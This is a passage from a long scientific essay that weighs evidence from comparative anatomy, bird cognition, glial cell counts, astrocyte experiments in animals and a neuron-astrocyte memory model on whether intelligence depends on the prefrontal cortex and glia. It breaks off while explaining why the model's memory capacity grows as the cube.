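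Later work has not settled the dispute. Garin, Garin and colleagues (2022), in *Multilevel atlas comparisons reveal divergent evolution of the primate brain*, compared 18 species of mammal. Human frontal and parietal lobes were larger than the trend in most mammals would predict, but consistent with those of Old World monkeys and apes. Amano, Tanabe and Ogihara (2025), in *Enlargement of the human prefrontal cortex and brain mentalizing network*, compared ten brains each from humans, chimpanzees and macaques, and again reported larger frontal regions in humans. They divided each region's volume by that of the whole brain, so their result supports the claim that these regions take up a larger share of the human brain, but it does not show that humans depart from the primate trend.

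The size difference between humans and chimpanzees also varies within the prefrontal cortex. *Investigating the role of the left inferior frontal gyrus in language evolution*, a recent review, cites a finding that, on the left side of the brain, one area important for speech is 6.6 times as large in humans as in chimpanzees. The prefrontal cortex as a whole is 4.5 times as large.

Neuron counts further weaken the case for a link between prefrontal share and intelligence. *The human cerebral cortex is neither one nor many* reports that the prefrontal region holds 7.6% of the cortex's neurons in humans and that comparable areas hold about 8% in mice, so this share can't explain why humans are more intelligent than mice. Humans do stand out in the absolute number of prefrontal neurons, which is about 1.3 billion if the share is rounded to 8% of the cortex's roughly 16 billion. Donahue and colleagues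 reply that neuron count is a poor measure of what a region can do, because prefrontal neurons in primates have more elaborate branches than neurons in the sensory and movement areas.

If absolute number is what matters, enlarging a design that other primates already had contributed a good deal to human evolution. This counts against premise 3, which assumes that enlargement adds nothing important. The comparison with AI is loose, however, because brains also changed in other ways as they evolved to be larger. Using the callosum border, Donahue and colleagues found that the white matter beneath the prefrontal cortex makes up 12% of all white matter in humans, 7% in chimpanzees and 5% in macaques, which suggests that connections changed as well as size. But *Comparing the Limbic–Frontal Connectome across the Primate Order* describes a similar layout, from lemurs to humans, in the main pathways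 between the prefrontal cortex and regions involved in emotion.

### Crows and parrots

Birds are a better test than other primates because they have no layered prefrontal cortex. Their last common ancestor with mammals lived about 320 million years ago. Most of the mammalian cortex has six layers of cells, while the corresponding part of a bird's brain, the pallium, consists largely of clusters of cells.

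Several bird species nevertheless solve problems that psychologists once thought only apes could solve. In 2018 von Bayern and colleagues gave eight New Caledonian crows a box with food out of reach and some short pieces that fitted together. Four of the crows joined two pieces into a tool long enough to reach the food, without training in combining them. In 2020 Bastos and Taylor taught six kea, a New Zealand parrot, that black tokens earned food and orange ones did not. When a person drew a hidden token from each of two jars, the birds tended to choose the hand that had reached into the jar with the higher proportion of black tokens, even when the other jar held more black tokens.

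Some of the most striking results have simpler explanations. In 2017 Kabadayi and Osvath reported that ravens chose a tool they would need many hours later to open a box, and took this as evidence of planning. Johan Lind replied with a computer model in which ordinary learning from rewards produced similar choices. The ravens had already used that tool to get food, so it could have become attractive in itself.

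Birds have the nidopallium caudolaterale (NCL), a region towards the back and side of the pallium, in place of a prefrontal cortex. The NCL receives information from all the senses, connects to areas that control movement, and has a rich supply of dopamine, a chemical messenger that is also important in the prefrontal cortex. In 1998 Hartmann and Güntürkün damaged the NCL of pigeons. The birds could still learn which of two signals brought food, but they had trouble when the experimenters switched which one did. People with frontal damage often have similar trouble in card-sorting tests when the sorting rule changes.

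Veit and Nieder (2013) recorded from single NCL neurons in crows. A crow saw a picture, then received a cue telling it whether to choose the same picture or a different one. Some neurons were more active under one rule than under the other, regardless of the picture or whether the cue was a sound or a colour. Wallis, Anderson and Miller had found such neurons in the prefrontal cortex of monkeys in 2001, using much the same task. Together with the effects of NCL damage in pigeons, the crow recordings are good evidence that the NCL helps a bird hold a rule in mind and act on it.

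Birds also pack their neurons more tightly. In 2016 Olkowicz and colleagues counted about 1.9 billion neurons in the pallium of a macaw, compared with about 1.7 billion in the cortex of a macaque, although the macaw's brain weighs less than a quarter as much as the macaque's.

In a 2025 study in *Science*, Rueda-Alaña and colleagues followed the development of neurons in chicks, geckos and mice. Adult birds and mammals have similar sensory circuits, but the neurons in them form at different times, in different parts of the embryo's brain, and with different genes active. The most likely explanation is that these circuits evolved separately in the two groups, rather than being inherited from a common ancestor and arranged differently.

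The separation is incomplete. In the same issue, Zaremba and colleagues reported that chickens share most types of inhibitory neuron (neurons that suppress the activity of others) with mammals and reptiles. Excitatory neurons have diverged more, although some still resemble mammalian types. Neither study examined crows or tested the NCL's role in intelligent behaviour, so the evidence that the NCL evolved separately is less direct.

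Birds can solve problems flexibly without a layered prefrontal cortex. A different structure in their brains does a similar job, holding rules and overriding habits, so flexible problem-solving may still require that function. If anything, this is more plausible given that animals on two distant branches of evolution both have a region for it. Comparisons with birds can't establish whether human-level intelligence is possible without a prefrontal cortex, because no bird has human-level intelligence. They also can't establish whether intelligence is possible without glia, because bird brains contain glia.

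### Small children and apes

General intelligence and social intelligence need not develop together. In 2007 Esther Herrmann and colleagues gave the same set of tests to 106 chimpanzees, 32 orangutans and 105 children aged about two and a half. Ten tasks concerned the physical world, such as following a reward as it moved between cups, judging which of two amounts was larger, or choosing a tool that worked. The other six were social, such as copying a demonstrated way of opening a tube, following someone's gaze, or understanding a gesture that showed where a reward was.

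On the physical tasks, the children and the chimpanzees both got about 68% right, and the orangutans about 59%. On the social tasks, the children got about 74% right, while both ape species scored between 33% and 36%. Herrmann and colleagues concluded that humans have specialised social skills, which develop early and let children acquire their culture's knowledge. On this view, human adults outperform apes at physical problems partly because they have spent years learning from other people.

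Frans de Waal and colleagues objected that the conditions favoured the children. A human tested everyone, so only the children dealt with a member of their own species. The children also had a parent nearby and had grown up with human gestures, while the apes sat behind a barrier. The objection is weaker for the physical tasks, because a human ran those too and the chimpanzees kept up with the children. But copying a person or reading a person's gestures depends on familiarity with people far more than choosing a tool does. The children did perform better on the social tasks, but the size of the gap may reflect upbringing and testing as much as inherited ability.

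Children of that age already have brains about three times as heavy as a chimpanzee's, yet they did no better overall on physical problems. A large brain alone therefore did not make them better at everything, though the prefrontal cortex keeps maturing into adulthood and the children may not yet have gained its full benefit.

In 2020 Simone Pika and colleagues adapted the tests for eight ravens. By four months of age, the ravens did about as well as the apes on most of the physical and social tasks, but worse on the spatial ones. Eight hand-raised birds are a small and unusual sample, and changing a test for an animal with a beak makes exact comparison difficult. But the result suggests that a layered prefrontal cortex is not necessary for ape-level performance on the social tasks either.

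### How many glia?

Koob's case for glia rests partly on his claim that more intelligent animals have more of them. The human brain has about one glial cell per neuron, or slightly fewer. Textbooks long gave the ratio as ten to one, but in 2016 Christopher von Bartheld and colleagues reviewed 150 years of cell counting and found that the evidence had never supported this. A newer method, which dissolves brain tissue into a suspension of cell nuclei and counts a sample of them, gives about 86 billion neurons and 85 billion other cells. Those other cells include the cells of blood vessels, so there must be fewer than 85 billion glia.

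The ratio of neurons to other cells differs greatly between brain regions. In the human cerebral cortex and the fibres beneath it, other cells outnumber neurons by nearly four to one. In the cerebellum, which lies at the back of the brain and holds most of its neurons, neurons outnumber other cells by about four to one. The ratio for a whole brain therefore depends heavily on how large its cerebellum is.

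In *Evolution of increased glia–neuron ratios in the human frontal cortex*, Sherwood, Stimpson and colleagues (2006) compared the same patch of prefrontal cortex in 18 species of monkeys and apes, including humans. Humans had the highest ratio, with 1.65 glia per neuron, compared with 1.20 in chimpanzees. Humans also had 46% more glia than the trend in the other species would predict for their density of neurons.

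Brain weight predicts the ratio of glia to neurons much better than neuron density does, and the human ratio was 5% lower than expected from brain weight. In the other species, the ratio rose roughly as brain weight to the power 0.23. The human brain in this sample weighed 4.1 times as much as the chimpanzee's, which should multiply the ratio by about 1.38. The chimpanzee's ratio was 1.20, so the predicted human ratio is 1.66, almost exactly the observed figure. Sherwood and colleagues attribute the extra glia to the energy needs of neurons with longer branches and fibres.

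Glia-to-neuron ratios also fit poorly with the idea that more glia mean more intelligence. Orangutans had a ratio of 0.98, below the howler monkey's 1.12, though these figures come from only two orangutans and one howler monkey. Within the human frontal cortex, the area that controls movement had the highest ratio, 2.19, while the areas associated with theory of mind and speech had ratios of 1.63 and 1.55. Whales, which have a larger cortex than humans, reportedly have even higher ratios.

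Pinto-Duarte, Bogue and colleagues (2025), in *Conservation of glial density and cell-type ratios within a brain region*, extended the comparison to humans, other primates, carnivores and rodents, and to other parts of the brain. They found that the density of glia in a given region hardly differs between species. The front of the piriform cortex, which processes smell, has about 43,500 glia per cubic millimetre in all the species they measured there. The entorhinal cortex, which contributes to navigation, has about 11,000.

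The ratio of glia to neurons rises roughly with the fourth root of brain volume, so a brain 16 times as large has about twice the ratio. The ratio rises because neurons are further apart in larger brains, while glia are no more densely packed.

Pinto-Duarte and colleagues conclude that a circuit's function depends as much on its glia as on its neurons. Their counts support the narrower claim that glia probably matter, since each region has its own typical density and mixture of glia, and evolution has preserved these for a long time. Counts cannot show whether glia process information or keep neurons working, because a stable density is consistent with either role.

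### Human astrocytes and Einstein's brain

The better comparative evidence for glia concerns their appearance rather than their number. In 2009 Nancy Ann Oberheim and colleagues examined human astrocytes, mostly in tissue surgically removed from patients with epilepsy. The main type was about 2.6 times as wide as in rodents and had about ten times as many main branches. Calcium waves also spread several times faster through human astrocytes. The researchers estimated that one human astrocyte covers between 270,000 and 2 million synapses, compared with 20,000 to 120,000 in rodents. They calculated these figures from the space an astrocyte fills and the usual density of synapses in that tissue.

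A human astrocyte is larger than a mouse's and could influence many more connections. But human and mouse brains differ in many other ways, so comparing them cannot separate the effect of larger astrocytes from the effect of larger or more numerous neurons. Testing the effect of astrocytes requires changing the glia while leaving the rest of the brain alone, which researchers have tried to do by grafting human glial cells into mice.

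Koob also appeals to the brain of Albert Einstein, which a pathologist removed in 1955 and kept. In 1985 Marian Diamond and colleagues counted the neurons and glia in samples from a prefrontal area and a parietal area on each side of the brain, and compared them with the same areas in 11 other men. Only Einstein's left parietal area had significantly more glia per neuron than the comparison brains.

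The psychologist Terence Hines later pointed out that the researchers had made 28 comparisons, seven in each area, and only one had reached the usual threshold for significance, which allows a 5% chance of a false positive in each test. If the tests had been independent, the chance of at least one false positive would have been 1 − 0.95²⁸, or about 76%. The tests overlapped, so the real figure would be lower, but a single positive result among so many is weak evidence. Einstein was also older when he died, at 76, than the other men, whose average age at death was 64. Even a sound parietal result would not support the combined argument about glia and the prefrontal cortex, because neither of Einstein's prefrontal samples differed significantly from those of the other men.

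## Experiments on glia in living animals

Researchers study what glia contribute to behaviour by changing the glia in some animals and comparing those animals with untreated ones. Most of these experiments interfere with a rise in calcium inside astrocytes.

### From norepinephrine to a weaker synapse

One well-studied signal starts with norepinephrine (also called noradrenaline), a transmitter that a small group of brainstem neurons releases over much of the brain when an animal is alert or startled. Norepinephrine attaches to receptors on the astrocyte. According to the review *Mechanisms and Functional Outcomes of Astrocytic Ca2+ Signaling*, the receptors trigger the production of a small molecule, IP3, which opens channels that let calcium flow out of a store inside the cell. The main such channel in astrocytes is IP3R2.

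The astrocyte then releases ATP, which cells also use as fuel, and enzymes outside the cell break it down into adenosine. *Emerging roles of astrocytes in hippocampal circuitry and behavior* explains that in the hippocampus, which many kinds of memory depend on, the adenosine attaches to receptors on the sending neuron. That neuron then releases less transmitter when it fires, which weakens the synapse.

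A signal crosses an ordinary synapse in about a millisecond. The astrocyte's calcium usually starts to rise a second or more after norepinephrine arrives, and it can stay high for tens of seconds. Once ATP is outside the cell, it becomes adenosine within about a second. The synapse then weakens over several seconds and may stay weak for minutes. These rough figures vary with the brain region and the stimulus, but they fit the contrast in *A neural-astrocyte architecture implements a hybrid automaton for evidence accumulation* (Vedovati, Monosov and colleagues, 2026) between neurons, which work in milliseconds, and astrocytes, which take seconds to minutes. A person can read a word aloud in about half a second, so the astrocyte's signal is too slow to be one of the steps between seeing the word and saying it, but it can change how the circuit behaves over the next minute.

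In a much faster process, astrocytes also absorb glutamate, the brain's main excitatory transmitter, within milliseconds of a synapse firing. According to the review *ASTROGLIA*, they turn it into glutamine and pass that back to the neurons, which use it to make new glutamate. This process also affects the synapse, by ending one signal and supplying material for the next, but it doesn't depend on calcium the way ATP release does.

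Gliotransmission is the release of chemicals from astrocytes onto neurons. *Chronic Stress and Astrocyte Dysfunction in Depression* lists glutamate, D-serine, ATP and GABA among these chemicals. Astrocytes' signals can strengthen synapses as well as weaken them. In *Hes5+ astrocytes potentiate primary afferent Aδ and C fiber-mediated excitatory synaptic transmission*, for example, stimulating astrocytes in the spinal cord strengthened synapses that carry signals there from the body. The effect of an astrocyte's signal therefore depends on where the astrocyte is and what it releases.

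### Human glia in mouse brains

In *Forebrain engraftment by human glial progenitor cells enhances synaptic plasticity and learning*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2013) injected human glial progenitors, immature cells that can become astrocytes or oligodendrocytes, into newborn mice whose immune systems were too weak to reject them. When the mice grew up, their brains contained many human astrocytes. According to *Recent molecular approaches to understanding astrocyte function in vivo*, a 2013 review, these cells kept their large size, complicated shape and fast calcium signals.

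The mice with human cells learned better than their untreated littermates. *Clever glia* (Spitzer, Agathou and Karadottir, 2013) lists three of the tests, which measured how well a mouse learned to fear something paired with an electric shock, how well it found the escape hole in a maze, and whether it noticed that a familiar object had moved. The object test involves no shock, so the gain wasn't just a stronger reaction to pain. Han and colleagues also grafted mouse glia into some mice, and those mice did not improve, so neither the injection nor the extra cells as such caused the gain.

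Human glia seem to have worked by helping the mouse's own neurons strengthen their synapses. Synapses that have been very active can stay stronger for hours or longer, which neuroscientists call long-term potentiation. In slices of hippocampus from the mice with human cells, this strengthening was larger and lasted longer. The human astrocytes released TNF-alpha, a signalling protein better known for its role in the immune system, and the mouse neurons responded by adding glutamate receptors to their synapses.

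Han and colleagues' experiment shows that human glia can improve a mouse's memory for places and threats. That is very different from solving unfamiliar problems, so the experiment doesn't establish that we owe our intelligence to glia, a possibility Spitzer and colleagues raise. The change the researchers traced was in the mouse's synapses. If the finding holds, human glia adjust how readily neurons learn.

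It is also unclear which human cells caused the improvement. Some of the grafted cells never matured into astrocytes, and the 2013 review notes that these could have contributed. Later work from the same laboratories found that grafted progenitors keep multiplying and gradually replace the mouse's own. In a similar experiment, *Human PSEN1 Mutant Glia Improve Spatial Learning and Memory in Aged Mice*, most of the surviving cells were precursors of oligodendrocytes. A better maze score also may not mean better glia, since the human cells that improved spatial learning in that study carried a mutation that causes Alzheimer's disease in people.

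### Giving up when effort fails

A study of young zebrafish gives the clearest example of an astrocyte signal that controls an animal's behavior. Zebrafish larvae are transparent, so researchers can watch cells throughout the brain while the animal behaves. Yu Mu and colleagues (2019) held larvae still in front of a moving pattern. When a larva tried to swim, the pattern shifted as though the larva were moving forward. The researchers then stopped the pattern from responding. The larvae tried harder at first, but after repeated failures they stopped trying to swim for a while.

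Neurons that release norepinephrine fired when a swimming attempt failed, and calcium in a type of astrocyte in the brainstem rose further with each failure. When the researchers destroyed astrocytes of this type, the larvae were less likely to give up. When they activated the astrocytes artificially, the larvae stopped swimming. Normal larvae rarely pause, but those with overactive astrocytes were passive more than half the time, according to Janelia, the research campus where Mu and colleagues worked.

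The calcium works like a leaky counter. Suppose, using invented numbers, that each failure adds 1 unit, half of the calcium disappears every 20 seconds, and the larva stops when the total passes 2.5. Three failures two seconds apart bring the total to about 2.8, so the larva gives up, but three failures a minute apart never bring it above 1.2, so the larva keeps trying. A slow cell suits this task because a signal that lasted only a few milliseconds would be gone before the next failure several seconds later.

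Three papers in *Science* in May 2025 took this further. Chen and colleagues found that in zebrafish the norepinephrine makes astrocytes release ATP, which turns into adenosine outside the cells and suppresses swimming through receptors on neurons. Lefton and colleagues found much the same chain in the mouse hippocampus. Norepinephrine normally weakens synapses there, but this effect disappeared when astrocytes lacked receptors for it and was unchanged when neurons lacked them. Guttenplan and colleagues worked mainly on fruit flies, in which a chemical relative of norepinephrine determines whether astrocytes respond to other transmitters. Astrocytes from rodents showed a similar effect. Changing this pathway in the flies altered their behaviour.

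Because similar findings come from fish, flies and rodents, they are less likely to reflect a quirk of one species or method. But the mouse study mostly measured synapses in brain slices, so it doesn't show how much the pathway affects a mouse's behavior. Giving up is also a simple response. People with frontal damage who keep sorting cards by an old rule also fail to drop something that has stopped working, but healthy people in that test go on to find a new rule, while the larva just stops. The larva does this without a prefrontal cortex, so it is awkward evidence for an argument that human-level intelligence requires both a prefrontal cortex and glia.

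### Memory

Adamsky and colleagues (2018) tested whether activating astrocytes can improve memory. Using a technique called chemogenetics, they gave astrocytes in the mouse hippocampus an artificial receptor that responds to a drug, so that an injection would activate those cells and not the neurons around them. Mice that received the drug while learning to associate a place with a shock remembered the place better the next day. Directly activating neurons badly impaired memory.

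Activating astrocytes may have had a different effect from activating neurons because its effect depended on what the circuit was already doing. Astrocyte activation raised neuronal activity when the mouse was learning something, but not when the mouse was in its home cage. It therefore seems to have amplified the activity involved in the task, while driving the neurons directly added activity unrelated to it.

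*Activation of astrocytes in hippocampus decreases fear memory through adenosine A1 receptors* (2020) reported that activating astrocytes in the same region made fear memory worse. The researchers used optogenetics, in which light opens a channel that the cells have been genetically altered to carry, and switched on the light after the animals had learned. Adamsky and colleagues also used light in some experiments, but they activated the cells during learning and found that memory improved. The timing therefore probably explains more of the disagreement than the use of light does, though the two groups also used different light-sensitive proteins.

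The laboratory that found the improvement later reduced astrocyte activity in mice during learning. The mice remembered the shock the next day but not weeks later. The treatment had disrupted signals during learning from the hippocampus to the anterior cingulate cortex, part of the frontal lobe. This suggests that a lasting memory needs this connection from the start.

Two recent papers in *Nature* report that particular groups of astrocytes take part in particular memories. Williamson and colleagues (2024) labelled hippocampal astrocytes in which the gene Fos had switched on while mice learned to fear a place. Reactivating these cells made the mice freeze in a place where nothing bad had happened to them. Deleting the gene NFIA from the labelled cells impaired recall.

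Dewa and colleagues (2025) studied what happens in astrocytes when a mouse recalls a frightening experience. The experience leads some astrocytes to make more norepinephrine receptors over about a day. If the mouse then recalls the experience, those astrocytes receive signals from the neurons involved in the memory together with a burst of norepinephrine, and they switch on the gene Fos. Interfering with this process changed how stable and precise the memory was.

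This is the closest that experiments have come to Koob's idea that thoughts reside in glia. Some theorists have proposed that astrocytes store memories, but the results can be explained without that. Neurons may store the memory, and activating the labelled astrocytes beside them could bring it back by exciting those neurons. To show that the astrocytes themselves store the memory, researchers would need to recover it from them after the relevant connections between neurons were gone.

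### Astrocytes in the prefrontal cortex

A few studies address both parts of the question by examining astrocytes in the prefrontal cortex of mice. Applying their results to humans requires some caution because the mouse region lacks the layer of small, densely packed neurons found in much of the human prefrontal cortex, and anatomists disagree about how closely the two regions correspond.

Mederos and colleagues (2021) removed a receptor for GABA, the main inhibitory transmitter, from astrocytes in the medial prefrontal cortex of mice. Nearby neurons fired differently, some of the region's electrical rhythms changed, and the mice did worse on tasks that required them to keep a goal or a recent choice in mind. The researchers then used light to activate the altered astrocytes, and working memory recovered. In normal mice the same stimulation improved performance.

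The recovery shows that the mice had not suffered a permanent injury, since their neurons could still support the task when the astrocytes supplied the missing activity. The result is also the best direct link between glia and the function Miller and Cohen propose for the prefrontal cortex, maintaining a goal and using it to guide behaviour. It doesn't show whether the astrocytes carry information about the goal or only keep neurons active enough to carry it. Steady light holds no information about the task, so it could more easily make up for lost neural activity than for lost information about the goal.

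Noh and colleagues (2023) put pairs of male mice into opposite ends of a narrow tube, where the dominant one usually pushes the other out. Activating astrocytes in the upper part of the medial prefrontal cortex made a mouse more dominant, and inhibiting them made it less so. The astrocytes released glutamate, which increased excitation, and ATP, which reduced inhibition. This shows that prefrontal astrocytes can alter a social behaviour in mice. But pushing a rival out of a tube doesn't require empathy, so the result provides little evidence about the part of the original argument that concerns empathy.

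Oligodendrocytes also affect learning. The myelin they wrap around axons can make signals travel about 100 times as fast, according to BrainFacts' *Brainy Mice with Human Brain Cells*. McKenzie and colleagues (2014) deleted a gene that immature oligodendrocytes need to mature, so adult mice kept their existing myelin but could not make more. The mice were slow to master a running wheel with unevenly spaced rungs. Others that had learned the wheel before the deletion still ran well on it, so the problem was with learning, not running.

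Pan and colleagues (2020) used a similar method and found that mice without new myelin remembered a shock soon afterwards, but not as well a month later. Activity in their medial prefrontal cortex also did not change over that month in the way it did in other mice. New myelin probably matters because it alters when signals arrive, and a neuron responds more strongly to two signals when they arrive together than when they arrive apart. New myelin therefore contributes to learning, but in a very different way from Koob's calcium waves.

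### Mice that lack the calcium signal

If thought depended on calcium signals in astrocytes, an animal without them should be clearly impaired. Petravicz, Boyt and McCarthy (2014), in *Astrocyte IP3R2-dependent Ca2+ signaling is not a major modulator of neuronal pathways*, bred mice in which most astrocytes lacked IP3R2, the channel that releases stored calcium. The number of astrocytes with the channel fell by 82% in the hippocampus and 90% in the cortex. A mixture of drugs that normally triggers the signal raised calcium in 84 of 97 hippocampal astrocytes from ordinary mice, but in only 2 of 63 from the altered mice.

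The altered mice behaved almost exactly like their littermates. They balanced on a turning rod just as long, reacted to loud noises in the same way, and showed no clear difference in anxiety. In a raised maze with two walled and two exposed arms, for example, the altered mice spent 29.9% of their time in the exposed arms and their littermates spent 32.8%. Given the spread of the scores, the true difference could range from about 8 percentage points less time for the altered mice to 2 points more, so this test rules out a large effect but not a modest one.

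To test memory, the researchers had 46 altered mice and 53 controls find a platform hidden under the surface of a pool. Both groups learned equally fast. The researchers then moved the platform to the opposite side, so the mice had to abandon the place they had learned. Petravicz and colleagues included this step to test flexibility and prefrontal function. Again the groups did equally well. The researchers also removed the platform twice and measured how much time the mice spent searching the correct quarter of the pool. The groups differed by about 4 percentage points the first time and 2 the second. Neither difference was significant, although the first does not rule out a small effect on memory.

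These results are strong evidence against the idea that ordinary mouse behaviour depends on large calcium signals in astrocytes. The mice had lacked the channel from early in development, so their brains might have compensated for its absence. Petravicz and colleagues thought compensation was unlikely to hide deficits in so many kinds of behaviour. Their argument is not fully convincing, because a brain that develops without the signal could adjust in every region. Removing the channel from adult mice, as they suggest, would be a better test.

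The mice may also have kept some of the calcium signal. *IP3R2-Mediated Astrocytic Ca2+ Transients Are Critical to Sustain Modulatory Effects of Locomotion*, a 2025 study, found that astrocytes without the channel still had small, scattered rises of calcium. Neurons in the part of the cortex that receives signals from the whiskers were about as active as in normal mice, but running no longer increased their activity. This loss would not show in a mouse resting in a cage, and it might not show in a test of balance or swimming.

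Another 2025 study, *Astrocyte Store-Released Calcium Modulates Visual Cortex Synapse Development and Circuit Function*, found that mice without the channel did not respond normally to a dark shape growing larger overhead, which mice usually treat as an approaching predator. Neurons in their visual areas also responded less to what the mice saw. However, both 2025 studies used mice that lacked the channel throughout the body. Petravicz and colleagues had avoided such mice because cells outside the brain, including some in the heart, also use the channel. The abnormal behaviour could therefore have a cause outside the brain, though the weaker activity in visual areas fits an effect within it.

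The 2018 review *Functional Roles of Astrocyte Calcium Elevations* found only "modest evidence" for effects on cognition in studies that block the signal, and predicted that better tools would reveal more. Memory and prefrontal studies published since then partly support this prediction. Still, the results fit together more easily if astrocyte calcium adjusts circuits in certain states, such as alertness or repeated failure, than if all thought depends on it.

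### Does gliotransmission happen in a healthy brain?

In 2018, the *Journal of Neuroscience* published two opposing articles on gliotransmission. Todd Fiacco and Ken McCarthy, who was also one of the researchers behind the 2014 mice, argued that astrocytes do not release transmitters onto neurons under normal conditions. Iaroslav Savtchouk and Andrea Volterra replied that the evidence against gliotransmission rested on doubtful assumptions. Both sides accept that researchers can make astrocytes affect neurons in the laboratory. They disagree about whether astrocytes do so on their own, at the strengths and times that occur in a living animal.

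The sceptics gave mouse astrocytes a receptor that neurons lack and used it to raise calcium, but nearby neurons did not respond. This is one of their main arguments against the idea that calcium triggers the release of transmitters. Savtchouk and Volterra answered that flooding the whole cell with calcium may not have the same effect as a brief rise in one fine branch next to a synapse. That is plausible, but it also weakens some of the evidence for their own view, because experiments that find an effect often use strong artificial stimulation too. Petravicz and colleagues raise this problem about experiments that stimulate astrocytes with light. The light opens channels that let several kinds of ion into the cell, so neurons may be reacting to a disturbance that would never occur naturally.

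The two sides also disagreed about whether adult astrocytes have the receptors and machinery needed for gliotransmission. The glutamate receptor that many early experiments relied on is common in astrocytes of young mice but scarce in adults, and surveys of gene activity found little sign of the machinery that neurons use to release transmitter in packets. Savtchouk and Volterra pointed out that a survey that averages over many cells can miss a small, distinct group. In 2023 a team including Volterra reported such a group in the hippocampus, with the machinery to release glutamate. If this is right, the sceptics' description would fit most astrocytes, and only a few would release glutamate in this way.

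A little evidence comes from people. The review *Human astrocytes* describes an experiment on brain tissue surgically removed from patients with epilepsy. Adding ATP raised calcium in astrocytes, and neurons then showed more of the slow currents that glutamate from astrocytes is thought to cause. But epileptic tissue may behave differently from healthy tissue, and adding ATP is another form of artificial stimulation.

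The work on norepinephrine avoids several of these objections. Adult astrocytes respond strongly to norepinephrine, the animal's own neurons can supply it, and the release of ATP need not use the same machinery as the release of glutamate. But this work departs from the original tripartite synapse model, in which an astrocyte adjusts the synapse it surrounds. In the newer experiments, a signal about the animal's general state reaches many astrocytes at once, and they adjust many synapses together. O'Neill, Whitehouse and colleagues (2026) want to build astrocyte-like parts into AI, but they write in *Astrocyte Biocomputing* that researchers do not yet understand how astrocytes affect whole networks in living brains.

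### Support and computation

In 2014 Lima and colleagues injected a poison that kills astrocytes into the medial prefrontal cortex of rats. The rats then did badly at working memory and at switching from one rule to another, much like people with frontal damage. But neurons in the same area were also dying, and the surviving neurons had lost some of their branches. The rats may have failed because their neurons had lost the support that astrocytes provide, so the experiment doesn't show that astrocytes themselves carry out the computations these tasks require.

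Killing astrocytes harms neurons because astrocytes remove glutamate and potassium, which, as *The Astroglia Syncytial Theory of Consciousness* notes, poison neurons if they build up. Blocking only the astrocytes' calcium signal is a more careful method, but it doesn't solve the problem completely. Petravicz and colleagues discuss an earlier experiment by Tanaka and colleagues, who weakened the calcium signal in mice and found slightly worse memory in the water maze. The astrocytes had also pulled back from the synapses, along with the proteins that absorb glutamate, so the experiment had disrupted glutamate removal as well as the calcium signal.

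Norepinephrine raises calcium in hippocampal astrocytes through one type of receptor, and through another it makes them release lactate, which neurons use as fuel while a memory forms. Calcium in the parts of an astrocyte that touch blood vessels can make those vessels narrow, according to *Modulation of the Neurovascular Unit by the Locus Coeruleus–Norepinephrine System*. An experimenter who changes astrocyte calcium may therefore also change the local blood supply.

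An astrocyte counts as computing only if its output depends on its inputs in a way that the rest of the brain uses to determine what to do. A behavioural deficit alone does not show this. Researchers would also need to find that the astrocyte's activity tracks something relevant to the task, that changing this activity changes behaviour in the expected direction, and that the neurons stay healthy and supplied throughout. Mederos and colleagues removed a signal and then restored it with light, which helps meet the last requirement because light could not have revived dead neurons.

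The zebrafish experiment comes closest to meeting all three. Calcium in the astrocytes tracks recent failures, destroying the astrocytes makes the fish less likely to give up, and activating them makes the fish stop. Starved or poisoned neurons would probably make a fish swim less, but the fish without these astrocytes swam for longer. Lack of support from astrocytes is therefore unlikely to explain that result, though it could still explain why fish stopped when the astrocytes were artificially activated.

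The final step of a signal can sometimes work without the astrocyte. In the 2020 study in which shining light on astrocytes weakened fear memory, a drug that acts on the same receptors as adenosine also weakened it. The drug could replace the astrocytes' signal, but the experimenters had to choose when to give it. In the zebrafish, the timing of the signal depends on how much calcium has built up in the astrocytes.

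## Mathematical models of what glia compute and what they would cost to copy

To copy an astrocyte in software, a programmer needs an exact rule for what inputs it receives and how it responds. Kozachkov, Slotine and Krotov propose such a rule for memory in *Neuron-Astrocyte Associative Memory* (2023; published in PNAS in 2025).

An associative memory recovers a stored pattern from a damaged or partial copy, much as a person recognises a song from a few notes. In the standard model, which John Hopfield published in 1982, a memory is a pattern of active and inactive neurons. The network stores it by strengthening connections between neurons that are in the same state and weakening the others. When the network starts from a damaged copy, the neurons switch one another on and off until the network settles into the stored pattern.

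### Three equations for one astrocyte

Kozachkov and colleagues add an astrocyte to a network of this kind. There are N neurons, every pair has a synapse in each direction, and the astrocyte wraps a branch around every synapse. That makes about N² synapses and N² branches. Leaving out constant inputs, the equations are:

τₙ dxᵢ/dt = −λxᵢ + Σⱼ gᵢⱼφⱼ

τₛ dsᵢⱼ/dt = −αsᵢⱼ + φᵢφⱼ + ψᵢⱼ

τₚ dpᵢⱼ/dt = −γpᵢⱼ + Σₖₗ Tᵢⱼₖₗψₖₗ + gᵢⱼ

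In the first equation, xᵢ is the voltage of neuron i and φᵢ is its firing rate. The voltage rises with the firing of the other neurons, each weighted by the strength g of its synapse. In the second, s is the state of a synapse, which increases when the neurons on both sides fire together and also depends on ψ, the signal from the astrocyte branch. In the third, p is the calcium in a branch. It rises with the strength of the branch's own synapse and with signals from other branches, and T sets how strongly each branch affects each of the others. The terms with minus signs make every quantity fade if nothing sustains it, and the three τs set how fast the variable in each equation changes.

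To find what the astrocyte contributes, consider the point at which the network has settled and nothing changes any more. Kozachkov and colleagues drop the fading terms for synapses and branches to keep the algebra simple. The second equation then gives ψᵢⱼ = −φᵢφⱼ, so each branch's signal depends on the firing of the two neurons at its synapse. The third gives gᵢⱼ = −Σₖₗ Tᵢⱼₖₗψₖₗ, which equals Σₖₗ Tᵢⱼₖₗφₖφₗ. Each synapse's strength now depends on the activity of distant pairs of neurons. Putting this into the first equation removes the synapses and branches altogether:

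τₙ dxᵢ/dt = −xᵢ + Σⱼₖₗ Tᵢⱼₖₗφⱼφₖφₗ

Each contribution to a neuron in this model depends on three other neurons, rather than one as in Hopfield's network, so the interaction involves four neurons. One such term describes how neurons 2, 3 and 4 act on neuron 1 when firing rates can only be 1 or −1. Neuron 2 pushes neuron 1 one way if neurons 3 and 4 are in the same state, and the other way if they are in opposite states. The astrocyte carries information about neurons 3 and 4 to the synapse between neurons 2 and 1, which neither of them touches.

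### Why the capacity grows as the cube

To store memories, Kozachkov and colleagues set each T to a sum in which each memory contributes the product of the four neurons' states in that memory. The push towards each stored memory then depends on the cube of its overlap with the network's present state, where overlap is the number of neurons that match the memory minus the number that don't. In Hopfield's network, the push depends on the overlap itself.

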